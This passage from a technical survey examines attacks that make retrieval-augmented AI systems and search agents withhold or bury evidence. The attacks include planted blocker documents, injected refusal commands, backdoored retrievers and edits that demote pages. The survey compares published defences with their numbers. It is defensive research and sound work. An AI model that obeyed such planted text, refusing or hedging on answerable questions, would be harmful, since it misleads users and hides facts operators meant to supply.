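An agent that finds nothing can reword its search, which gives the evidence another chance to reach the top-k. Suppose an attacker displaces the evidence for 80% of possible wordings. If searches were independent, three would all fail only 51% of the time (0.8³). But an agent's searches are not independent, because they concern the same question, use the same retriever and build on earlier results. Rewording should help most when the attacker has copied one exact query, less against a hub that lies close to every wording, and least against a corrupted retriever. In the cathedral experiment, at least 99.8% of triggered questions returned the article in every round.

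The agents in that experiment searched more when the trigger was present, averaging 3.0 rounds instead of 2.2 on HotpotQA with E5, but the extra searches didn't restore accuracy. In one published example from the suppression attack, the agent correctly answered after one search that J. G. Ballard wrote *Empire of the Sun*. With the trigger added, it searched five times, reached its limit and returned no valid answer. Other examples ended in wrong answers, and the accuracy figures don't separate wrong answers from cases with no valid answer.

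Xu and colleagues argue that the harm compounds because irrelevant passages lead the agent to write worse queries. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the agent with a system that searches only once, so later rounds may have increased the harm or partly reversed it. The agent may also have answered some triggered questions from its training, which a test without retrieval would reveal. The trigger persisted because the retriever received the original question every time. An agent that sent only its own rewritten query might drop the trigger by accident.

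Extra searching can also be the attacker's goal. Xu and colleagues trained another backdoor to return passages that kept the agent searching. At its strongest, the backdoor increased the number of rounds by 78% to 88% and reduced exact matches by 22 to 26 percentage points.

Most results for blockers were measured on systems that retrieve only once, so they don't establish how agents cope with suppression. *KidnapRAG* (2026) makes a similar point about earlier black-box attacks on RAG in general. Two other studies tested agents with clean retrievers and planted documents, but neither measured the effect of suppression separately.

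Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the user's. On the web-search benchmarks, these documents competed with the ordinary results for a fixed number of places. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across three agents and four benchmarks. The drop reflects both the loss of ordinary results and the agents sometimes adopting the answer to the other question.

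The agents' scores fell by very different amounts. Tongyi DeepResearch fell from 69.3% to 52.0% on one benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 74.3% to 71.0%. Planted snippets appeared in both agents' search results in all 100 runs the researchers examined, but Tongyi opened a planted document in 74 runs and Gemini in two. Averaged over four benchmarks, Gemini lost only about 0.3 points, partly because the added documents helped it on one of them. An agent that chooses carefully what to open can therefore tolerate many planted snippets, provided the evidence is also in its results.

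Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, planted pages that praised invented brands. Ten agents, which could search and open pages for up to ten rounds, resisted the false recommendations substantially better than systems that received all the retrieved text at once. Telling the agents to be cautious made them check more, but those that had already accepted a fake brand rarely corrected themselves. The agents' advantage may not carry over to suppression, because an agent can investigate a suspicious recommendation but has no particular reason to keep looking when evidence is missing.

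## Defences once a blocker has been retrieved

When a blocker reaches the prompt, the prompt usually also contains the evidence, so the operator can still recover the answer. Some defences remove the blocker before the model reads it, and others limit its influence on the reply. In the published tests, defences that stop optimised tokens or plain commands mostly fail against blockers written as ordinary prose.

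### Filtering by perplexity

The cheapest defence is to reject text that no person would write. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the text consists of tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$, and the model gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it, then

$$\mathrm{ppl}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a phrase. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. The perplexity would also be 4 if each token were one of four equally likely options. If an attacker replaced the last token with a random one of probability 1/8,000, the perplexity would rise to 40.

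Shafran and colleagues used Llama-2-7b to measure the perplexity of about 680 optimised blockers and the 250 genuine documents that the retriever returned for the same queries. Average perplexity was 290.64 for the blockers and 15.93 for the genuine documents.

The reported AUC of 0.05 for this filter is close to a perfect result, despite being so low. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. At 0.5, the score is no better than chance at separating the groups. At either 0 or 1, it separates them completely, because an operator can reverse the direction of the test. Given the two averages, the blocker must have had the higher perplexity in 95% of pairs and the genuine document in the other 5%.

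An operator can't tell from the AUC how many genuine documents the filter would reject. A threshold that caught nearly every blocker but rejected 1% of genuine documents would remove about 26,000 of them from a collection the size of Natural Questions. These would probably include many tables, lists of names and passages in other languages, so a strict filter could itself suppress evidence.

The test covered only optimised blockers. Results are very different for DEJA's documents, which a language model writes to make replies vague. Zhang and colleagues also scored these documents with Llama-2-7b, and their AUC is the share of pairs in which the planted document had the higher perplexity.

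| Question set | Mean perplexity, genuine text | Mean perplexity, DEJA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

On Natural Questions, the filter is barely better than guessing, because genuine passages vary widely, with a standard deviation of 101, while DEJA's documents stay close to their average. The filter works somewhat on HotpotQA, but Zhang and colleagues found that any useful threshold would also reject many genuine passages.

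The 0.197 for FiQA is low, like the 0.05 for optimised blockers, but it means the opposite, that DEJA's documents read more smoothly than genuine financial text in about 80% of pairs. A filter that rejects high perplexity would therefore discard genuine passages and keep the planted ones. Rejecting low perplexity instead would help on FiQA but do worse than chance on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues point out that it would also reject the most fluent genuine passages. It would presumably reject much of what companies now write with a language model's help, too.

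TabooRAG, which invents a risk related to the question, also evades the perplexity filter. Li and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 and found that the scores of TabooRAG's documents overlapped with those of clean text, while the scores of optimised blockers and MutedRAG's documents were clearly different.

### Rewording the query or the documents

An operator can reword each query before the search, in case the blocker depends on the exact wording. Shafran and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4-Turbo write five paraphrases of each query while leaving the blockers unchanged. In nearly every setting, the retriever still returned the blocker for 59% to 79% of the paraphrases, even though each blocker starts with a copy of the original query.

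The jamming rate nevertheless fell to between 2% and 16%. For example, when the blocker was meant to make Llama-2-7b refuse by citing a lack of information, 68% of the paraphrased queries retrieved it but only 10% went unanswered. Most of the protection therefore came from the model's response to the new prompt. The search had fitted the blocker's tokens to one exact query, so changing the query made them less effective.

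Rewording also has drawbacks. Without a blocker, 5% to 14% of paraphrases, depending on the model, failed to get an answer when the original wording had received one, and 6% to 10% got an answer when the original had not. Some of the remaining jamming may therefore be due to the rewording. In one case, GPT-4-Turbo translated a question about the Holi festival into Hindi, and Llama-2-7b took it to be about Passover. Each paraphrase also requires an extra model call, which can add several seconds.

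An attacker could adapt by optimising a blocker against several phrasings at once, which Shafran and colleagues did not test. This multiplies the number of model calls by the number of phrasings. Where staff choose from a fixed list of questions, the attacker might also predict the paraphrases and prepare a blocker for each.

Rewording is much less effective against blockers that work through their meaning. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to paraphrase the queries for DEJA, with Llama-2-7b as the target model.

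| Question set | Soft failures, original wording | Soft failures, paraphrased | Hard failures, original wording | Hard failures, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96.74% | 91.30% | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| FiQA | 97.80% | 94.5% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| HotpotQA | 85.06% | 83.91% | 11.49% | 13.79% |

On HotpotQA, soft failures fell slightly, but hard failures rose by more. Their combined rate rose from 96.6% to 97.7%, so the defence recovered no answers overall.

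Against TabooRAG, with GPT-5.2 as the target, paraphrasing lowered the share of blocked queries from 68.5% to 43.8% on MS-MARCO, but only from 76.3% to 74.1% on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, the share rose slightly, from 94.5% to 95.4%. TabooRAG's documents already begin with a paraphrase of the query instead of a copy, which may be why a further paraphrase often makes little difference.

Paraphrasing the documents instead of the query would destroy most optimised token strings. When Shafran and colleagues paraphrased the blockers, the jamming rate fell below 10% in every case. They don't consider this a realistic defence, because the operator would have to paraphrase every document in the collection and could distort the facts. Paraphrasing would probably not stop DEJA or TabooRAG, because a faithful paraphrase of their documents would repeat the false claims.

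### Retrieving more documents

Retrieving more documents makes a single blocker a smaller share of the prompt. Shafran and colleagues tested this defence on 50 Natural Questions queries, excluding those that went unanswered even without an attack. The table shows the jamming rates for optimised blockers.

| Documents retrieved | Llama-2-7b | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 72% |
| 5 | 66% | 39% |
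| 7 | 59% | 38% |
| 10 | 51% | 26% |

Larger contexts helped Vicuna-7b much more than Llama-2-7b, but neither model became safe. With seven documents, some prompts already exceeded the models' length limits, and truncating them can distort the results. Newer models accept far longer prompts, so this limit matters less today, although the operator still pays for the extra text.

DEJA did at least as well with more documents in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number from four to ten, soft failures rose from 85.6% to 92.2% with Mistral-7B and from 96.7% to 98.9% with Llama-2-7b. They attribute this to the model's attention settling on the planted text regardless of how much surrounds it. A longer list of passages may also contain more small discrepancies, which would make the claim that sources disagree easier to believe. An optimised blocker doesn't benefit in this way,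 because each additional document makes the prompt less like the one used to optimise it.

Li and colleagues varied the number of retrieved documents from one to ten and found that TabooRAG could become more effective as the number grew. This may be partly because a longer list is more likely to include TabooRAG's document. With five documents on Natural Questions, the retriever returned it for only 82.4% of queries.

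More sophisticated retrieval didn't keep the document out either. On the same question set, the blocked share with GPT-5.2 was 76.3% with dense retrieval alone and 84.3% with BM25 added. A Qwen3 reranker after dense retrieval raised it to 89.8%, because the document then reached the prompt for 98.1% of queries. Rerankers favour passages that closely match the question, and TabooRAG writes its documents to do that. A BGE reranker made almost no difference (77.8%).

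### Screening for injected commands

Blockers that contain commands are a form of prompt injection, so an operator can use any defence against prompt injection, such as a classifier that looks for commands in documents. Li and colleagues tested Prompt-Guard-86M, a small classifier from Meta, by screening every new upload and leaving flagged ones out of the index. They didn't screen the existing collection, so the filter could not remove genuine documents already in it.

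The table shows the average share of queries blocked across their nine models and three question sets.

| Attack | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety warning (SafeRAG) | 50% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG aimed at refusals, five documents | 42% | 25% |
| Optimised blocker | 30% | 7% |
| MutedRAG | 18% | 6% |
| TabooRAG | 66% | 62% |

The filter nearly eliminated the safety warnings. With GPT-5.2, their rate on HotpotQA fell from 87.7% to zero. The filter also stopped most optimised blockers, although these contain no readable command. The classifier probably treats strange token strings as suspicious because attackers use similar ones to jailbreak models.

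TabooRAG lost only four percentage points on average, because its documents describe a risk without specifying how the model should respond. Its largest losses were on HotpotQA, where the rate with GPT-5.2 fell from 94.5% to 76.0%.

The timing of the filter also matters. Li and colleagues also applied Prompt-Guard to all the retrieved passages just before the model answered. TabooRAG then blocked 83.1% of HotpotQA queries with GPT-5.2, and on the other two question sets it blocked slightly more queries than with no filter. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter sometimes removed genuine passages and kept the planted one, leaving the model with less evidence. The HotpotQA rates are based on only about 65 queries, so the gap between 76.0% and 83.1% is about five queries.

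### Training models to ignore commands in documents

Another option is to fine-tune the model not to obey commands in the retrieved text. StruQ and SecAlign both put the operator's instructions and the outside data in separate parts of the prompt. StruQ trains the model to give the desired response even when the data contains a command. SecAlign also trains it to make the undesired response less likely.

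Shafran and colleagues tested both on 20 Natural Questions queries that the models answered without an attack. The table gives jamming rates for blockers designed to make the model say it lacked the information to answer.

| Model | Blocker | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Optimised | 60% | 80% | 15% |
| Llama-7B | Instruction | 45% | 60% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Optimised | 35% | 40% | 5% |
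| Llama-3-8B | Instruction | 55% | 15% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Optimised | 35% | 50% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Instruction | 70% | 20% | 0% |

Shafran and colleagues conclude that StruQ defeats injected instructions. This is roughly true for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, where the instructions jammed 10% to 25% of queries across the three target refusals, but not for Llama-7B, where they still jammed 40% to 60%.

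Optimised blockers worked better under StruQ in eight of the nine combinations of model and target refusal. Some of these increases amount to a single query out of 20, but with Mistral-7B and a safety refusal as the target, their success rate rose from 25% to 65%, or from five queries to thirteen.

Shafran and colleagues say that StruQ resists simple attacks better than optimised ones. This explains why optimised blockers still work against StruQ, but not why they work better than they do against the undefended model. Perhaps the fine-tuning made the models more likely to abstain whenever a prompt looked unusual. Repeating the test with random tokens instead of optimised ones would show whether this is so.

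SecAlign was much more effective. With it in place, optimised blockers jammed at most 20% of queries and instructions at most 10%. However, a model trained to disregard some instructions may also disregard legitimate ones, as SecAlign's developers acknowledge. Shafran and colleagues did not measure how either defence affected the quality of ordinary answers.

StruQ and SecAlign will probably be less effective against DEJA and TabooRAG. A model can ignore a document's instructions and still use its claims, and a RAG system has to rely on its documents to some extent to answer. Neither research group tested either defence.

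### Judging whether a document is credible

If a planted document looks normal and contains no command, an operator might still catch it by examining its content. Li and colleagues tested several such checks on TabooRAG. The table shows the share of queries blocked with GPT-5.2.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Relevance to the query | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
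| Plausibility check | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Fake-news classifier | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Second check of each refusal | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |

The relevance check removes passages that don't fit the question. This is a weak test for a blocker, since the attacker has already made the document relevant to get it retrieved. The fake-news classifier helped most on Natural Questions but hardly at all on MS-MARCO. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the documents planted for MS-MARCO's practical questions look less like news.

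The plausibility check uses a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. On Natural Questions, it accepted 96.3% of TabooRAG's documents. When Li and colleagues removed the invented dates, events and file names, leaving vague warnings, it accepted 14.8%, and the attack blocked 11.1% of queries. The check therefore usually accepts a detailed warning, whether or not the details are true. Comparing the details with an independent record might work better, but such a record may not exist for an obscure hotel or employee.

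In the last defence in the table, the system checks whether each refusal was justified. This defence made almost no difference. The planted document supplies a reason to refuse, so a checker that accepts the document will also accept the refusal.

Rejecting documents that contain a whole query would catch the blockers of Shafran and colleagues, but DEJA can work without copying the query. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the copied query and the topical opening from DEJA's document, it still reached the prompt for 68.5% of HotpotQA queries, compared with 98.7% for the full version. The filter would therefore make attacks like DEJA less reliable but wouldn't stop them.

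### Checking the reply

Other defences examine the model's reply instead of the documents. Zhang and colleagues tested three against DEJA. Self-RAG is a model trained to decide when to retrieve and to criticise its own output. In chain-of-verification, the system drafts an answer, questions it, looks for support and revises it. Citation checking tests whether the sources support the reply.

| Question set | Defence | Soft failures | Hard failures | Total |
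|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 90.9% | 0.0% | 90.9% |
| | Self-RAG | 66.7% | 9.4% | 76.1% |
| | Chain-of-verification | 61.6% | 1.1% | 62.7% |
| | Citation checking | 85.5% | 0.0% | 85.5% |
| FiQA | None | 95.2% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| | Self-RAG | 68.1% | 24.2% | 92.3% |
| | Chain-of-verification | 77.3% | 0.0% | 77.3% |
| | Citation checking | 93.4% | 0.0% | 93.4% |
| HotpotQA | None | 82.0% | 4.2% | 86.2% |
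| | Self-RAG | 60.2% | 24.5% | 84.7% |
| | Chain-of-verification | 57.1% | 8.4% | 65.5% |
| | Citation checking | 81.6% | 5.4% | 87.0% |

Self-RAG reduced soft failures, but on FiQA and HotpotQA it did so mostly by turning vague replies into refusals, so the total number of failures hardly changed. Refusals are still somewhat better for users, who can see that the question went unanswered. But Self-RAG replaces the language model as well as adding a check, so some of the refusals may be unrelated to the attack.

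Chain-of-verification did best, cutting total failures by 18 to 28 percentage points. It prompts the system to look again for a specific answer, which the genuine passages still contain. But on every question set, more than 60% of queries still failed, and each answer requires several model calls.

Citation checking had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues explain that these defences detect invented facts or open refusals. A reply that describes a conflict between sources passes the check because it is faithful to the retrieved documents, including the attacker's document, which does report a conflict.

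### Reading each document alone

In all the defences so far, the model reads the blocker and the evidence in one prompt unless a filter has removed the blocker. RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), avoids this by having the model answer from each document separately and then combining the answers. A blocker can spoil the answer to the prompt that contains it, but it can't affect what the model writes when it reads the inspection report.

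One version of the method combines replies by their keywords:

1. Ask the model the question once per document, and tell it to reply "I don't know" if the document doesn't help.
2. Discard the replies that say "I don't know".
3. Count how many of the remaining replies contain each keyword.
4. Keep the keywords that reach a threshold.
5. Have the model answer the question from those keywords, without the documents.

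If n replies remain after the second step, the threshold is

$$\mu=\min(\alpha n,\;\beta)$$

where α is a share of the replies and β is an upper limit that stops the threshold from growing too high.

Suppose the system retrieves ten documents about the Lindenhof's fire inspection, and one of them is a blocker. Four of the nine genuine documents report that the hotel failed, and one describes an older inspection that it passed. The other four don't help, so the model abstains when it reads them. With α = 0.3 and β = 3, the outcome depends on what the model replies when it reads the blocker alone.

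| Reply to the blocker alone | Replies counted | Threshold | Keywords kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 5 | 1.5 | failed (4) |
| The records conflict | 6 | 1.8 | failed (4) |
| The hotel passed | 6 | 1.8 | failed (4), passed (2) |

If a blocker produces a clear "I don't know", the system discards the reply and the blocker has no effect. A vague reply about conflicting records counts as an answer, but it adds only one to the count for each of its keywords. The blocker does most damage when it gives the same result as the outdated report, because "passed" then reaches the threshold and the model has to choose between two contradictory words.

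The system must treat abstentions separately here. If it counted each "I don't know" as a vote, the four unhelpful documents and the blocker would outnumber the four that report the failure, and the system would refuse to answer. Even without an attack, the vote would be tied.

### What the guarantee covers

RobustRAG comes with a certified guarantee, which means that for some queries its developers can prove that no blocker of any kind would spoil the answer. Let P be the ten documents the system would retrieve without an attack, and let $\mathcal{A}_m(P)$ contain every possible set of results after an attacker inserts m documents with any wording in any position. If F is the whole system, g the reference answer and M a measure of how well a reply matches it, the guarantee for query q is

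$$M\big(F(q,P'),\,g\big)\ge\tau\qquad\text{for every }P'\in\mathcal{A}_m(P)$$

where τ is the required quality. Nobody can test every possible document, but nobody has to. In the example, the blocker affects the final prompt only through one reply. That reply can change the number of replies counted and add one vote to any keyword. If we ignore all the other words in the replies, the only possible outcomes are "failed" alone or "failed" and "passed" together. The developers can run the last step on both. If the final answer is right each time, the query has a certificate for m = 1.

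The guarantee has several conditions:

- The attacker inserts no more than m documents, and the remaining genuine ones stay as they were.
- The genuine documents that stay in the results contain enough evidence. Each planted document can push one genuine document out of the top ten.
- The model gives the same reply whenever it receives the same prompt.
- The developers know the right answer. They can therefore certify test questions and report what share of them is safe, but an operator can't certify a new question from a user.

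The main drawback is the extra computation. Ten documents require eleven model calls instead of one, although ten of them can run in parallel and each prompt is short.

### Where isolation fails

The method relies on several documents giving the same answer. Suppose only one genuine document reports the failed inspection and the model abstains on the other eight. If the blocker produces "I don't know", it still does no harm, because only one reply remains and the threshold drops to 0.3. If it produces any other reply, the threshold is 0.6, and one vote is enough for both "failed" and the blocker's keywords. The method then passes both to the model without favouring either, and the query is unlikely to receive a certificate.

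Evidence that appears in only one document can also disappear without an attack. If four other genuine documents lead to off-topic replies instead of abstentions, five replies remain and the threshold is 1.5. The system discards "failed" because it has only one vote. Facts that someone wants to hide may often appear in only one document, since a hotel with one bad inspection report has more to gain from suppression than a hotel whose failure made the national news.

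The defence has a more basic problem with questions that require several documents. Suppose a user asks whether the mayor's hotel passed its inspection. One document says that the mayor owns the Lindenhof, and another says that the Lindenhof failed. Neither answers the question alone, so the model abstains twice and the system discards both replies, even without an attack. Most HotpotQA questions have this form, so a system that handles many of them would lose many correct answers by using this defence.

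Enough blockers can also defeat the method. With β = 3, any keyword that appears in three replies reaches the threshold, however many genuine documents contradict it. Blockers that only produce abstentions get no votes, but they still take up places in the results, and ten of them would leave no evidence.

The drawback of discarding abstentions is that the system becomes less likely to refuse. If none of the genuine documents contains the answer, a single planted falsehood may supply the only reply left, and the system will accept it. An operator worried about false answers as well as refusals could require at least two matching replies, but would then lose every fact that appears in only one document.

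### Removing contradictions first

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also begins by getting an answer from each document alone, but it uses the answers to choose documents. It links two documents in a graph if their answers contradict each other, then looks for the largest group with no links inside it, favouring documents that the search engine ranked higher. The model writes its final answer from that group.

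In the hotel example, the outdated report contradicts the four documents about the failure, so the largest consistent group contains those four and excludes the report. It would also exclude a blocker claiming that the hotel passed. The final prompt contains whole documents instead of keywords, which should preserve more detail.

However, an "I don't know" contradicts no other answer, so a blocker left in the graph would always join the largest group and reach the final prompt along with the evidence. The system therefore has to remove all documents that lead to abstentions before it draws the graph, which again discards documents that are useful only in combination.

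Soft failures may be harder to remove. If the blocker makes the model reply that accounts of the inspection differ, a contradiction detector might not flag this as contradicting the statement that the hotel failed. The blocker would then join the four genuine documents in the final prompt and could make the model hedge as before. RobustRAG should resist this better, because its final prompt contains only keywords, not the blocker's text.

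These predictions remain untested. The experiments on RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG used attacks that try to make the system give a false answer. The other defences in this section have all been tested against attacks that try to stop it from answering, but Shafran, Zhang, Li and their colleagues did not test isolation. RobustRAG's certificate covers refusals in principle, since it allows the planted document to contain anything and an "I don't know" would count as a wrong answer. In practice, how many queries the system would still answer under TabooRAG or DEJA depends on how often several retrieved documents each contain the full answer. An operator could measure that on their own collection before paying for the extra model calls.

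## Protecting evidence that would otherwise never be retrieved

Every defence in the previous section works on text that the retriever has returned. If the report on the Lindenhof's failed inspection has fallen to 40th place, a method such as *ReliabilityRAG* can't select it. The documents that are retrieved may all be genuine, in which case the prompt contains no hostile text for a defence to find, as it would with a blocker.

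Displacement requires documents that score higher than they should, so a defence that keeps these documents out also protects the evidence they would have displaced. The defence does little against demotion, and can make the problem worse if it removes the edited page altogether.

### Two defences tested against demotion

*Someone Hid It!* (Li et al., 2026) describes an attack that appends ten tokens to a page. Li and colleagues wrote that they knew of no defence that applied to it, and they tested perplexity filtering and reranking themselves.

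The added tokens raised the perplexity of every attacked document. But a filter that discarded documents above the 100th-highest perplexity in the original collection would have caught only 2.7% to 11.4% of the attacked documents, depending on the question set. This filter is very lax, since it would discard only about 0.2% of the original documents, and a stricter one would catch more. Discarding an edited page, though, would also keep its evidence from being retrieved, which is what the attacker wanted. The operator needs to clean the page or restore an earlier version.

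Measuring perplexity over a whole page can also hide a short insertion. Suppose a passage of 110 tokens has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker appends ten tokens that each have a probability of 1/10,000. The ten tokens alone have a perplexity of 10,000, but the perplexity of the whole passage rises only to 34. On a page of 1,000 tokens, it would rise only to 21. Scoring short stretches separately should therefore work better, and the operator could remove just the suspicious stretch. However, this would also flag part numbers and formulas.

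A reranker can help only if the document reaches it. If the retriever sends the reranker 50 candidates and an edit moves the inspection report from 20th to 60th place, the reranker never processes the report. If the report falls only to 40th, a good reranker could still put it first.

Li and colleagues tested two combinations of retriever and reranker. The table gives the NDCG over all candidates for EmbeddingGemma followed by a small Qwen3 reranker.

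| Question set | 25 candidates, before | After | 100 candidates, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.212 | 0.182 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| Psychology | 0.236 | 0.222 | 0.276 | 0.264 |
| Biology | 0.249 | 0.231 | 0.323 | 0.289 |
| Robotics | 0.175 | 0.181 | 0.211 | 0.203 |

Every score fell except for the small rise on robotics, and all the scores for the other combination, a BGE retriever and reranker, fell too. On economics with 50 candidates, the loss was 13% both with the reranker (from 0.230 to 0.200) and without it (from 0.245 to 0.214). A larger pool made no consistent difference either. The relative loss shrank from 14% to 11% on economics but grew from 7% to 11% on biology.

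These figures don't distinguish documents that missed the pool from documents that reached it but scored low with the reranker. Both may have happened, since Wang and colleagues had already shown that a few added tokens can sharply lower a page's rank in a ranker that processes query and document together.

Training could make a reranker more resistant, but the training has to target the right kind of edit. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) trains a reranker on pairs of an honest page and a version rewritten to rank higher in AI search, teaching it to prefer the honest one. A second set of pairs teaches it to prefer other relevant pages over the rewritten one. To resist demotion, a reranker would instead need pairs in which a page and its sabotaged version should get the same score.

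Training the retriever would help earlier in the process. Tran and colleagues describe methods that make embeddings less sensitive to misspellings. These methods are closer to a defence against demotion, because a misspelling can also make a relevant page harder to find. However, optimised tokens are a different kind of disturbance.

### Searching in more than one way

Keyword search should resist appended tokens well, because the page keeps all its original words. With customary settings, BM25 multiplies the rarity of each shared word by

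$$\frac{2.2\,n}{n+1.2\,\big(0.25+0.75\,\tfrac{|d|}{\bar{\ell}}\big)}$$

where n is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the collection. For a word that occurs once in a document of average length, 110 tokens, the factor is 1.00. Ten more tokens lower it to 0.96. Changing the words themselves is more effective. BM25 treats "inspection" with one look-alike foreign letter as a different word, so the operator should convert such characters to ordinary ones before indexing.

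Merging the two lists can also push evidence down the ranking. Under reciprocal rank fusion, a document that BM25 ranks first but that is missing from the dense list scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A document ranked 61st on both lists scores 2/121, or 0.0165. Dozens of mediocre documents could therefore outrank the top keyword result. Reserving a few places for the top results of each method would prevent this, but it would also admit more irrelevant text and let a promoted document get in by ranking high on either list.

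Adding a second embedding model might also help. Li and colleagues found that the same edit lowered Recall@50 by 15% on Qwen1.5-7B and by 6% on Jina v3. If the two models lost documents independently, about 1% would disappear from both (0.15 × 0.06), but if Qwen1.5-7B also lost every document that Jina v3 lost, 6% would. The published averages don't show how much the losses overlap. Li and colleagues tested the seven embedding models one at a time, so they didn't measure how this combination or a hybrid with BM25 would perform against their attack.

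### Scoring parts of a document

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, propose two defences that examine document contents. They tested both on Natural Questions and FiQA, using only promotion attacks, which add text to irrelevant documents to get them retrieved. Each of 512 queries had three such documents, chosen at random. Both defences lowered the attacks' success rate across four retrievers and four ways of writing the added text, including copying the query.

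RAGMask retrieves more documents than the system needs and hides a few tokens of each at a time. If hiding a group of tokens lowers the document's similarity to the query by at least a set amount, RAGMask deletes those tokens, on the theory that an attacker added them. It then reranks the documents.

RAGMask deletes tokens whose removal lowers a document's similarity to the query, which is the opposite of what countering demotion requires. Suppose the sabotaged inspection report still makes the candidate list with a similarity of 0.60. RAGMask would delete the words "fire inspection", because hiding them lowers the similarity to 0.40, and keep the attacker's tokens, because hiding them raises it to 0.75. An operator could reverse the rule and delete tokens whose removal raises the similarity, but would also have to apply it to documents outside the candidate list.

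RAGMask preserved retrieval better than RAGPart when there was no attack. However, Pathmanathan and colleagues counted a query as successful if it retrieved at least one relevant document, so losing one of several retrieved relevant documents would not lower the success rate.

RAGPart is more promising because it processes every document in the collection, including those the retriever would not otherwise return. The objection by Li and colleagues that existing defences overlook unretrieved documents therefore doesn't fully apply to it. It works as follows:

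1. Split each document into N parts and embed each part separately.
2. Average the vectors of every possible set of k parts.
3. Run one search for each set.
4. Return the documents that appear most often in the results.

With N = 5 and k = 3, each document has ten averaged vectors, one for each set of three parts. Tokens appended to the inspection report damage only its last part. Four of the ten sets leave that part out, and the other six average it with two undamaged parts, which dilutes the damage. In the worst case, the dilution is not enough and the report appears in only four of the ten result lists. By the same reasoning, an irrelevant document with one promoted part would appear in six.

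| Rule for accepting a document | Demoted evidence (4 lists) | Promoted document (6 lists) |
|---|---|---|
| It appears in every list | Lost | Kept out |
| It appears in more than half | Lost | Gets in |
| It appears in at least one | Kept | Gets in |

In this worst case, no rule protects against both attacks. Pathmanathan and colleagues expect dilution to work, and they count a set as spoiled only if it contains at least two damaged parts. By that count, one damaged part would spoil none of the ten sets, two would spoil three, and three would spoil seven. An attacker who can edit the whole page is therefore much harder to stop than one who can only add a comment at the end.

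Li and colleagues leave voting over parts of a document to future work, and RAGPart looks like a natural starting point. This approach would require many vectors, about 27 million for the Natural Questions collection at ten per document.

### Certified rankings

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, offer a mathematical guarantee for rankings. Their method, CertDR, replaces a ranker's score with an average over many copies of the document, each with randomly chosen synonyms. If $\bar f(q,d)$ is that average, on a scale from 0 to 1, no choice of synonyms can raise it by more than a quantity $o_d$, which depends on how much the synonym lists overlap. A list is certified for the top K if

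$$\bar f(q,d_K)-\bar f(q,d_{K+1})-\max_{d\ \text{below}\ K}o_d>0$$

where $d_K$ is the document in place K. Suppose the fifth document scores 0.70, the sixth scores 0.40, and synonyms can raise any score by at most 0.25. The difference is 0.05, so no lower document can enter the top five.

CertDR's guarantee protects evidence only from displacement by reworded pages already on the list, not from demotion or from newly added documents. Wu and colleagues leave the top K documents out of the attack because "there is no need to attack user's top search results". That is reasonable for search engine spam, but those are the documents that someone suppressing evidence would edit.

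The same proof could cover demotion by synonyms. Applied to 1 − f instead of f, it shows that no choice of synonyms can lower a document's average score by more than $o_d$. A document in the top K would therefore stay there, if the attacker edited nothing else, whenever

$$\bar f(q,d)-o_d>\bar f(q,d_{K+1})$$

In the example, the fifth document could fall to 0.45 at worst, which is still above 0.40. Wu and colleagues do not derive or test this version. It would not cover appended tokens, and it could not recover a page that the first stage missed, because CertDR only ranks 100 documents which that stage has retrieved.

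Even the original guarantee rarely holds. With K = 5 and a BERT ranker, it held for 13% of 200 queries on long web documents and 15% on short passages. For BM25, the figures were 3.5% and 4.5%. Averaging over altered copies also made the ranking worse, lowering the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first relevant result) from 0.44 to 0.36.

### Checks on edits and on the retriever

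Appended tokens raised every document's perplexity compared with its own earlier version, so an operator who keeps revision histories can use that version as a better reference point than the rest of the collection. The operator could also test retrieval directly, using a method borrowed from the attack. When someone edits a page, a language model would write several questions that the previous version answers, and the retriever would score both versions against them. If an edit lowered the inspection report's similarity from 0.96 to 0.55, below that of the hotel's breakfast page, the system could keep the old version in the index until a person had reviewed the change.

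Most real cases would be less obvious, since the edits by Li and colleagues rarely lowered similarity on the target retriever by as much as 0.05. An alarm sensitive enough to catch smaller drops would probably go off for many honest edits. Keeping old versions also risks stale answers, for example if the hotel has since passed a new inspection. The operator may also have no clean version to restore if the attacker edited the page before the operator first indexed it.

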